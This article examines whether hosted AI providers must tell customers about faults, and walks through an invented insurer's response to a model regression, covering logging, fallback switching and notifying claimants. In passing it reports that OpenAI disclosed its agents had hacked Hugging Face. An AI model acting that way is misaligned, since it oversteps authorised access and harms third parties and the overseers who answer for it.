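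A customer whose own product counts as high-risk under the AI Act will have to report serious incidents too, usually within 15 days. The law firm Freshfields notes that, before informing the authorities, the company may not investigate in a way that alters the system and could affect a later evaluation of the cause. A customer of a hosted model can follow this rule itself, but it can't stop the provider from installing a fix the same day.

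A company listed in the United States must disclose a material cybersecurity incident to investors on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. The rule covers systems the company uses but doesn't own, so a listed customer may have to disclose a break-in at its model provider, even if the provider is unlisted and doesn't have to file.

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Trigger | Deadline |
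|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 53 | Model provider | Companies building on the model | Offering the model in the EU | Kept up to date; answers within 14 days under the *Code of Practice* |
| AI Act, Article 55 | Provider of a model with systemic risk | AI Office, national authorities | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the *Code of Practice* |
| California SB 53 | Frontier developer | Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
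| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developer | State office for frontier AI | Critical safety incident | 72 hours |
| GDPR, processor | Provider or host | Customer | Personal data breach | Without undue delay |
| GDPR, controller | Customer | Data protection authority; affected people if the risk is high | Personal data breach | 72 hours; without undue delay for affected people |
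| DORA | Financial firm | Its regulator | Major computer incident | 4 hours after classification, 24 hours at most after awareness |
| US securities rules | Listed company | Investors | Material cybersecurity incident | 4 business days after judging it material |

### Does anyone have to announce a change in behavior?

Suppose OpenAI updates its serving software and GPT-6 Luna starts filing one in 20 of the insurer's complaints under general inquiries. Nobody has broken in, no data has leaked, and nobody has been harmed so far. None of the rules in the table clearly requires OpenAI to tell the insurer.

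The privacy and securities rules don't cover a bug in the serving software, because they require a breach of security or an unauthorized event. Under the two American state laws, an incident must involve deaths, injuries or a catastrophic risk. The closest thing to a change notice in either state is California's requirement that developers publish a report before they release a new or "substantially modified" model, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. But a serving bug doesn't modify the model in any ordinary sense, and the report covers features and risks, so it wouldn't help an insurer with its letters.

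The EU comes closer. The Commission's draft guidance on incidents in high-risk AI systems describes an incident as, roughly, an unplanned deviation in a system's performance (DLA Piper, 2025). GPT-6 Luna's new behavior would fit that description, but companies only have to report serious incidents, and whether a deviation is serious depends on the harm it causes. NIS2 arguably applies too, because its definition of an incident includes events that compromise the integrity of a service. A fault that corrupted many customers' answers for weeks might qualify as significant, though the directive was probably written with attacks and outages in mind.

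Article 53 also fails, because the documentation hardly describes behavior. The update would not change the model's license, size, architecture or release date. The insurer could ask OpenAI what had happened and rely on the *Code of Practice*'s 14-day limit for a reply. However, it would have to notice the problem first, and the reply might not come any sooner than a public explanation. If a customer had asked Anthropic on August 30, 2025 about Claude's odd answers, the 14 days would have ended on September 13. Anthropic publicly acknowledged the bugs on September 9.

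The documentation duty fits limits that a provider builds in on purpose better. Claude Fable 5's hidden limit on frontier model development was clearly a limitation of the product. A provider that left such a limit out of its documents would struggle to show that those documents gave customers a good understanding of the model, though Anthropic had disclosed this one.

The remaining law, DORA, works through the contract. If a bank's contract promised only availability, a supplier whose model became less accurate would still meet it. If the contract also promised, say, at least 95% accuracy on an agreed test set, the supplier would have to report a fault that threatened this figure, at least for a critical or important function. This seems to be the only way under current law for a customer to be entitled to notice that a model's answers have become worse, and the customer has to negotiate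 the accuracy term itself.

### What the standard terms promise

Most customers accept the provider's standard terms. In the terms they published in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Cloud did not promise that a model's answers would stay as good as they were when the customer signed up. Google came closest by promising to tell customers about material changes to its services if they had subscribed to such notices.

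Notice of retirement varies more. OpenAI's documentation lists six months and Anthropic's lists 60 days, but either company can edit its documentation, so a customer that depends on a notice period should have it written into the contract. In its general terms, Google Cloud promised 12 months' notice before discontinuing a service, unless it offered a materially similar replacement. A newer Gemini model would probably count as a similar replacement, which may explain how Google can retire individual models much faster.

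Cloud platforms usually guarantee uptime, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic did so for ordinary API purchases. Amazon promised 99.9% monthly uptime for Bedrock, which allows about 43 minutes of failure, and gave back 10% of the month's fees if uptime fell below that but stayed at 99% or above. The insurer spends about $6 a month on GPT-6 Luna. On terms like Amazon's, it would get 60 cents back for a three-hour outage, which would lower the month's uptime to 99.6%. These agreements also count only failed requests against uptime. A wrong answer that arrives on time counts as a success, as most of Claude's faulty answers in August 2025 would have.

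All three companies promised to report breaches of customers' personal data without undue delay, as the GDPR requires. In most cases they limited their liability to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months, and they excluded lost profits. For the insurer, that limit is about $75. It could easily lose a thousand times that much if a faulty model caused it to miss one legal deadline.

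### What large buyers have obtained

Negotiated contracts are mostly confidential, so the evidence is thin, but some of the extras are on public price lists. In 2025, OpenAI sold reserved capacity with a 99.9% uptime commitment, and both OpenAI and Anthropic agreed not to store approved business customers' prompts or answers. Such agreements may not carry over to a new model, as Claude Fable 5's 30-day storage requirement showed.

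Amazon, Google and Microsoft all offer financial customers contract terms written to satisfy DORA, including audit rights. Without the regulation, even a large bank might not have obtained these terms on its own. A bank outside the EU can ask for the same wording, since the supplier's lawyers have already approved it. The terms cover the cloud platform, however, so a customer should check whether they also cover another company's model sold there.

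Microsoft, which had invested billions of dollars in OpenAI, has obtained far more than any ordinary customer. Under their October 2025 agreement, Microsoft has rights to OpenAI's models through 2032, and it sets its own schedule for retiring the models it serves to customers.

Governments can bargain by offering permission as well as money. According to Xinhua, the Australian committee recommended letting companies train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. PM&C similarly advised the government to keep encouraging AI companies to set up research and training in the country, to increase its leverage over them. Neither recommendation has yet given Australia a right to early access.

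A firm's size alone doesn't seem to give it much insight into the models it uses. Most of the financial firms in the Bank of England's survey relied on vendors' assurances and contracts.

### Should providers have to tell customers more?

Providers don't oppose all new duties. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that OpenAI would support mandatory reporting of breaches like the Medicare one. In July, US Representative Greg Casar had called for mandatory disclosure of security incidents after OpenAI revealed that its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face (The National, 2026). These proposals mainly concern telling governments and the public about security incidents. A duty to tell every customer about faults and changes would go much further, and providers have some good reasons to resist it.

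Security is one reason to withhold details. A detailed notice about an unpatched vulnerability helps attackers find it, and one about a new classifier helps people get around it. This is a reason to leave out the technique, or to describe it only after the repair is finished, but a poor reason to say nothing. When an intruder is using stolen credentials, warning customers to replace their keys gives the intruder no new information, and every hour of delay leaves the intruder more time to use the credentials.

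Trade secrets are a weaker objection. A provider may not want competitors to know how it routes requests or at what precision it stores the weights, but customers rarely need those details. In September 2025 Anthropic's status log listed the affected models, the dates and, for one bug, the share of requests affected, and no competitor could have copied anything from it. The objection can also be abused. CalMatters describes the trade-secret label as a common way for companies to avoid sharing information about their AI models.

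The most practical objection is volume. A large provider may adjust its serving stack or classifiers several times a day. If it sent a notice each time, customers would filter the emails into a folder and miss the one that mattered. The Claude Code changelog already has this problem, with dozens of fixes in a single entry. The usual remedy is a threshold. A provider could write to customers only when it has confirmed that a fault made answers worse, or when it is about to make a change that its own tests show will noticeably alter them. It could put smaller changes in a machine-readable feed, so that a customer whose scores on a regression set suddenly drop can look up what changed that day.

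Providers can also argue that early notices are often wrong. Fireworks' first bulletin left out the datasets that customers later learned had leaked. But waiting doesn't guarantee accuracy, since OpenAI took 29 days to tell Services Australia and still got the credentials wrong. A provider can label a notice as preliminary and correct it later. Doing so honestly would probably carry little legal risk, judging by how the court treated SolarWinds' early announcements.

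A deadline would have limited benefits, though. Suppose providers had to tell customers within 72 hours of confirming a fault that affected answers. Anthropic knew about the reasoning bug by April 10, 2026, at the latest, so customers would have heard by April 13 instead of April 23. For the 2025 routing error, which Anthropic repaired on September 4, they would have heard only two days earlier. The rule wouldn't have helped during the month before that, when the error was spreading and Anthropic hadn't yet found it. A deadline that starts when the provider becomes aware of a fault might even discourage it from looking hard for faults.

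Ten days is still a long time for a company whose programmers are working with a faulty tool. A narrow duty to report confirmed faults, with the affected models and the start and end times, would add little work for providers, because they need to establish those facts to make the repair. Large customers may be able to negotiate this into their contracts. The insurer, which pays $75 a year, has no bargaining power and would gain the most from a legal minimum.

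## What should the customer do when an incident begins?

No law clearly requires a provider to announce that its model has got worse, so the customer may well first learn of the problem from its own tests. The case below, including its numbers, is invented.

An insurer uses a pinned model, bought directly from the developer, to summarize 20,000 claims a day, weekends included. The summaries save its adjusters (the staff who decide claims) from reading every file in full. Every second Tuesday, the insurer reruns a regression set of 1,000 old claims, and another AI model checks each summary against a list of facts that staff have agreed on. This Tuesday at 8 a.m., 921 summaries pass, down from 950 two weeks ago. Thirty-five claims that passed last time now fail, and six that failed now pass, a split far too uneven to be chance.

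Of the 35 new failures, 33 come from files of more than 20 pages. The summaries read well, but most give a subtotal from an early page as the amount claimed. A formatting fault would have been easier to catch. According to *A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026), written for engineers who run industrial equipment, broken formats are more likely than worse reasoning and easier to detect automatically.

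### The first hour

When an incident begins, a customer using a hosted model can contain it and preserve evidence at the same time, because pausing requests to the model leaves the customer's logs intact. The order matters on the customer's own server, where switching a machine off can destroy evidence. Published recommendations seem to conflict on what to do first. The *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, recommends making forensic copies before containing the incident. Microsoft advises stopping the harm first, ideally within an hour, while investigating.

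One engineer suspends the automatic deletion of logs and copies everything since the last good test, about 280,000 records, to storage that nobody can edit. Meanwhile, the claims manager holds payments on files of more than 20 pages. That delays about 3,000 claims a day, but the insurer can do it before anyone knows the cause.

Once the provider repairs the fault, nobody outside the provider can reproduce it to gather evidence. The insurer should therefore run its tests that morning and keep sending a few test requests to the faulty endpoint even after moving its real work elsewhere.

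### Locating the fault

The insurer first checks its own software. An engineer compares a saved request from two weeks ago, character by character, with today's request for the same claim. If they match, the insurer has not changed what it sends. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes free security advice, also recommends checking the code libraries between the application and the provider, since an update can alter requests without anyone noticing. The insurer then checks the scoring model by having it score the old summaries again. If about 950 still pass, the new summaries really are worse.

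Next, the engineer resends the saved requests for the 35 newly failing claims, ten times each. *When the Playbook Breaks* (Meghnagi, Ciccarelli and colleagues, 2026), an article by Deloitte consultants, advises investigators to rely mainly on logs rather than on repeating requests. A single repeated request would prove little, but 350 can show how often the fault occurs now. Suppose 210 of the new summaries give the wrong amount.

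The engineer then sends the same 350 requests to a cloud platform that sells the same snapshot.

| Direct from the developer | Through the cloud platform | Most likely place of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| Many errors | Few errors | The developer's serving stack or safeguard layer |
| Many errors | Many errors | The insurer's own software, or something both services share, such as the weights |
| Few errors | Few errors | The fault has ended, or it comes and goes |

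Only four of the platform's 350 summaries are wrong, so the weights are probably fine. This test works best if the insurer already knows how the platform normally scores, because the platform's settings may differ slightly. The insurer learns less if both services run on the same machines, as they might with Azure, where Anthropic operates the Claude service.

Checking status pages should take ten minutes. OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API Errors and Latency* explains that its dashboard initially combines all of a customer's projects, and that busy models can hide problems on quiet ones, so the customer should look at one model at a time. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025), a study of real serving failures, similarly recommends adjustable alarm thresholds for endpoints with little traffic. But a dashboard of errors and delays doesn't show wrong answers that arrive on time,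 and *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) adds that providers publish release notes but rarely disclose what a change made worse. The customer should therefore keep investigating even if the status page shows no incident.

### Sending the provider something it can use

The insurer should send the provider five to ten short examples, each with the request, the model's answer, the correct answer and the time, because a general complaint that the model has got worse gives a support engineer almost nothing to look up. It should also give the exact model name, the settings and the two counts, 210 of 350 and four of 350. Before sending the examples, it has to remove personal data and then check that the edited versions still trigger the fault.

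Each example also needs its request identifier, a code that the provider attaches to every reply. Anthropic asks customers to include it when they contact support about a particular request, and OpenAI recommends logging it in live products. A customer of Claude Platform on AWS gets two identifiers, one for Anthropic's support staff and one for AWS's. AWS also offers a log of individual model requests, but it only covers requests made after the customer configures it.

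If the provider keeps no prompts or answers, the identifier may lead only to routing records. Those could still show that all the faulty requests went to the same group of servers. The insurer should ask when the fault began and ended, and for a list of its affected requests by identifier. The list would let it find most of the faulty summaries in an afternoon, but it should plan on the provider not supplying one.

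### Continue, review, switch or stop?

*Test Before You Deploy* argues that "detection alone is not governance": somebody still has to decide what to do. Brennen (2026), in *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use, because finding the cause of a failure can take weeks. Brennen works for In-Q-Tel, a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies. The insurer's plan is a short table:

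| Extra faulty summaries | Decision |
|---|---|
| Under 0.5%, none serious | Continue, and rerun the regression set every day |
| 0.5% to 2%, or any serious fault at a lower rate | Continue, but staff check the riskiest claims |
| Over 2% | Switch to a fallback that passes the regression set that day |
| Over 2% with no working fallback, or any sign of tampering | Stop; adjusters read the files themselves, urgent ones first |

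The 2% comes from a rough calculation. Checking a summary takes two minutes and costs about $1.50 in wages. If a faulty summary costs the insurer $75 on average, in wrong payments and extra work, then a 2% fault rate also costs $1.50 per summary. Above that rate, checking every summary would be cheaper than accepting the faults, but the insurer switches because it doesn't have the staff for the 667 hours of checking a day, which would take about 83 full-time employees.

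The measured fall is 2.9 points, with a likely range of about 1.7 to 4.1, so the true fall could be just under the threshold. Under the plan, staff act on the measured figure anyway, because each hour of waiting adds about 25 faulty summaries.

A plan written in advance also protects against overreaction. The *Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, classifies AI systems by how well an organization can observe and control them. It warns that an organization that can control a system but not see what is wrong with it tends to take excessive countermeasures. Most customers of hosted models are in roughly this position.

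By 11 a.m. the insurer has run the whole regression set through the cloud platform, and 948 summaries pass, so it moves all its claims there. This is the easiest kind of switch because the prompt doesn't have to change. If the model had shown the same fault on the platform, the insurer would have switched to its tested fallback model from another provider.

The incident continues after the developer announces a repair. Microsoft recommends a watch period after each fix, and Meghnagi and colleagues want a full regression test before normal operation resumes. The insurer might require at least 940 passes on each of three consecutive days before moving a tenth of its claims back.

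### Finding the 7,200

The switch doesn't correct summaries that adjusters have already used. To find the faulty ones, the insurer first has to work out when the fault began within the 14 days since the last good test. Staff pick a day in the middle of that period and read 50 of its summaries of long files, where the fault is easiest to see. If about ten are wrong, the fault had already begun, so they try an earlier day. If none or one is wrong, they try a later day. Checking four days is usually enough and takes about seven hours. This method assumes that the fault started once and didn't stop.

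Suppose the problem began on a Thursday, 12 days before the alarm. The insurer produced 240,000 summaries between then and Monday night. If 3% were faulty, it has to find about 7,200 faulty summaries, and reading all 240,000 would take 8,000 hours.

Staff instead draw 2,000 at random, which takes 67 hours, and find 60 with the wrong amount. This gives an estimate of 3%, with a margin from about 5,600 to 9,200 faulty summaries in total. It also shows where they are:

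| Files | Summaries in 12 days | Faulty in the sample | Estimated faulty in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 20 pages | 36,000 | 57 of 300 (19%) | 6,840 |
| 20 pages or fewer | 204,000 | 3 of 1,700 (0.2%) | 360 |

Staff could find 95% of the faults in 1,200 hours instead of 8,000 by reading only the long files. The insurer can reduce those hours further by having a working model summarize the 36,000 long files again and using software to flag every file where the two amounts differ. With Claude Sonnet 5.5 at September prices, this would cost about $1,200 if the files average 15,000 tokens. Suppose the comparison catches 95% of the faulty summaries and wrongly flags 5% of the good ones. Staff would then read about 8,000 files in 265 hours and find about 6,500 of the 7,200 faults. They should also read 500 of the unflagged long files to estimate how many faults the comparison missed. Under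 these assumptions, about six of the 500 would be faulty.

Searching the short files the same way would take another 350 hours and find about 340 faults, or roughly one per hour. That estimate rests on only three faults in 1,700, so the true total could be anywhere from about 75 to 1,050. The insurer could limit the search to large or refused claims.

The insurer shouldn't rely on an automatic signal, such as the model's confidence in its own answer, to find the bad summaries until it has tested that signal on the 60 known faults. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tested whether such signals could find answers that were right before a model update and wrong after it. Flagging the 10% of requests where the new model was least confident caught 40% of the newly wrong answers in a mathematics test after one update, but none in a coding test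 after another. Faults in a serving stack may behave differently from those caused by model updates.

OWASP recommends reassessing everything a compromised model produced and checking it with another provider's model. Its chapter on third-party providers doesn't explain how to choose what to read when there are 240,000 items.

### When to tell the people affected

Staff should review the flagged files by urgency rather than date, starting with claims due for payment this week, because correcting those summaries can still prevent a payment error. They should then review refused or underpaid claims, prioritizing those where the claimant has limited time to appeal.

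A claimant whose claim is still open usually needs no notice, since the adjuster can correct the file before deciding. A claimant who received the wrong amount should get a notice and the correction as soon as a reviewer confirms the error. If one faulty summary in 20 led to a wrong decision, 360 people are affected, and those already identified shouldn't have to wait until staff have found the rest.

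The 72-hour deadline in European privacy law probably doesn't apply, because the summaries were wrong but nobody leaked them. A European insurer would still have to assess whether the incident was major under DORA, which has a much shorter deadline.

Notifying people is harder if the insurer can't identify who was affected, perhaps because it deleted the summaries after a week. It may then have to write to all 36,000 people with long files and offer to recheck their claims, even though about four in five were unaffected. Setting a deadline for this in advance, such as 30 days after the alarm, keeps the insurer from putting off the letters indefinitely because its search is unfinished.

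### Breaches, tampering and withdrawals

A customer usually learns of a breach from a supplier's message or an unexpected bill, not from a falling test score. Replaying prompts would waste time. The insurer revokes keys, cuts connections and lists the data the supplier held. Legal deadlines may already be running. The insurer then reviews what it sent to the supplier, whether or not the model's answers were right.

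The insurer should suspect tampering when the errors benefit somebody. Suppose the wrong amounts were always too high and always on invoices from one repair company. An engineer can change only the company's name in a test file. If the error disappears, the insurer should stop using the model immediately, even if the fault affects only one claim in 10,000. It should not move to the same snapshot on another host, because the weights may have been altered. It should telephone the provider's security team instead of filing a support ticket, and record everyone who handles the evidence. A later return to normal scores would prove little. Meghnagi and colleagues also warn that safeguards may stop a leading AI model from analyzing malicious text. They suggest arranging access to an alternative beforehand, such as an open-weight model on an isolated machine.

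When a provider withdraws a model, the cause is usually known, and the insurer can go straight to its fallback. But customers often notice late. *When the Model Retires* (2026), a study of open-source applications, found that four in five migrations from retired models happened after the model had stopped responding. The share was higher where providers had given less notice. Many of the failures were silent. The insurer could have a silent failure if its software caught the error and saved an empty summary. A calendar entry for each retirement date and an alarm for empty responses would prevent most of these problems.

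### What to log, and whom to name

Each step on that Tuesday depended on something the insurer had recorded earlier:

| Log field | What fails without it |
|---|---|
| Time, in UTC | Dating the start; matching the provider's account |
| Complete request, with settings | Ruling out the insurer's own changes; replaying prompts |
| Complete answer | The look-back |
| Provider's request identifier | Getting the provider to trace a request |
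| Model name requested and returned, host, region | Working out which service was faulty; noticing a substitute model |
| Stop reason and token counts | Noticing refusals, cut-off answers and added hidden text |
| Versions of the prompt, harness, gateway and scoring model | Finding out which of them changed |
| Claim number, and the decision based on the summary | Finding the people affected |
| Supplier, key used and kind of data sent | Responding to a breach |

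The Coalition for Secure AI lists 12 fields, including the prompt, the answer, the model version and any tools the model used. The list has a code for linking events across the customer's own systems, but it omits the provider's request identifier and what the customer did with the answer. Without a record of what the customer did, it would be hard to find the 360 people.

These logs contain a lot of personal data. Meghnagi and colleagues recommend treating them as a sensitive archive, with strict access controls, a fixed retention period and masking where possible. However, a request with the names and amounts masked may no longer reproduce the fault. The insurer already stores the claim files, so it can log a file's number and hash instead of a second copy, as long as it keeps the original file unchanged. A retention period of 90 days seems reasonable, because Anthropic took 35 days to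 acknowledge its 2025 routing error and a look-back takes weeks more.

The insurer also has to name the people who will respond. Meghnagi and colleagues count at least four natural owners of an AI incident and warn that no one responds when ownership is unclear. In the Coalition's sample plan, an incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, and lawyers are consulted before an engineer does it. The insurer should get the lawyers to agree to its thresholds beforehand, or the switch at 11 a.m. may have to wait for a meeting. It also needs a claims manager who can judge harm, someone to write to the provider, and a deputy for each role.

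The contact list should include the provider's support and security teams, the cloud platform, the gateway company and the insurer's regulators. The provider also needs a contact at the customer, preferably a shared address that somebody reads every day.

### What the published guides cover

Most published guides are written for incidents that involve an attacker, even though, by Brennen's count, 95% of 169 AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 did not. The count is only a rough indication because it comes from news reports and predates today's chatbots.

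Under the Coalition's framework, providers and customers divide responsibilities, and customers should set rules for dealing with model vendors. Its six sample playbooks (each a step-by-step plan for one kind of incident) cover poisoned training data, malicious prompts and similar attacks, but not a provider's faulty update. Most customers of a hosted model cannot use some of the framework's remedies, such as copying the weights or restoring an earlier version.

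OWASP comes closest to the insurer's problem, with a four-page chapter on attacks on model providers. Much of its advice, including fixed test inputs, detailed logs and a demand that the provider explain the cause, would work equally well for an accidental fault. Its example response times for a critical incident fit less well. They allow 15 minutes to contain the problem, four hours to remove the cause and eight hours to restore service. The insurer could contain the problem and restore service in time by switching away from the affected model, but it depends on the provider to remove the cause.

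Microsoft's three stages of incident response are to stop the harm in the first hour, look for related cases over the next 24 hours, and then fix the source. These stages suit a company that runs its own models, but a customer can follow the first two. Microsoft also mentions unexpected behavior after an update as a warning sign, but it gives no procedure for a fault at a supplier.

| Guide | Fault at a provider without an attacker | Evidence of testing |
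|---|---|---|
| Coalition for Secure AI | General duties and contacts; no playbook | Recommends quarterly exercises |
| OWASP | Useful steps in a chapter about attacks | Recommends exercises |
| Microsoft | One warning sign | Describes its own practice, without results |
| Meghnagi and colleagues | Outside their definition of an incident | Recommend an exercise within 90 days |
| Brennen | Included in principle, as an unintentional failure | Runs 60-minute role-plays, one about a biased deepfake detector |
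| AI Safety Institute | Concepts; procedures to follow later | Imagined scenarios |

The guide with the best-documented testing is CISA's AI playbook, which covers how companies and the government share information rather than how a customer repairs its own service. CISA reported that about 150 specialists helped shape it through two tabletop exercises, in which people talk through an imagined incident. None of these guides comes with published results from a real upstream fault, so the advice rests mostly on general experience of incident response.

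Official guidance may not fill the gap soon. *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, May 2026) presented NIST's plans for two sets of recommendations, one on attacks on AI and the other on misuse and malfunction. The second set would focus on harm to national security and public safety, so it probably wouldn't cover wrong claim summaries. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda published in July 2026, still lists incident playbooks as work to be done, with separate tasks for providers and for the organizations that use their models. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) says standard formats for evidence also still need to be developed.

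### What a small firm can leave out

OWASP suggests a response team of five to seven people even for companies with fewer than 200 employees. That seems too many for an insurance broker with 12 staff that uses a model to summarize 50 claims a day. It probably needs only two people who can each switch the model off, plus an outside lawyer and a technician they can call.

The broker also doesn't need a scoring system for severity, a second host for comparison or most of the statistics. It produces 600 summaries in twelve days, and two people can read them all in a little over a day. If 3% are faulty, they would find about 18.

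The broker still needs the logs, because it can't create them afterwards. It should also have a fallback that somebody has tried, a page with its contacts, keys and thresholds, and a regression set of perhaps 100 claims, which would catch a large fault but not a three-point fall. Once or twice a year, it could spend an hour switching to the fallback and looking up what the model wrote about one client 12 days earlier. If either task takes all afternoon, the broker can fix the problem before a real incident.
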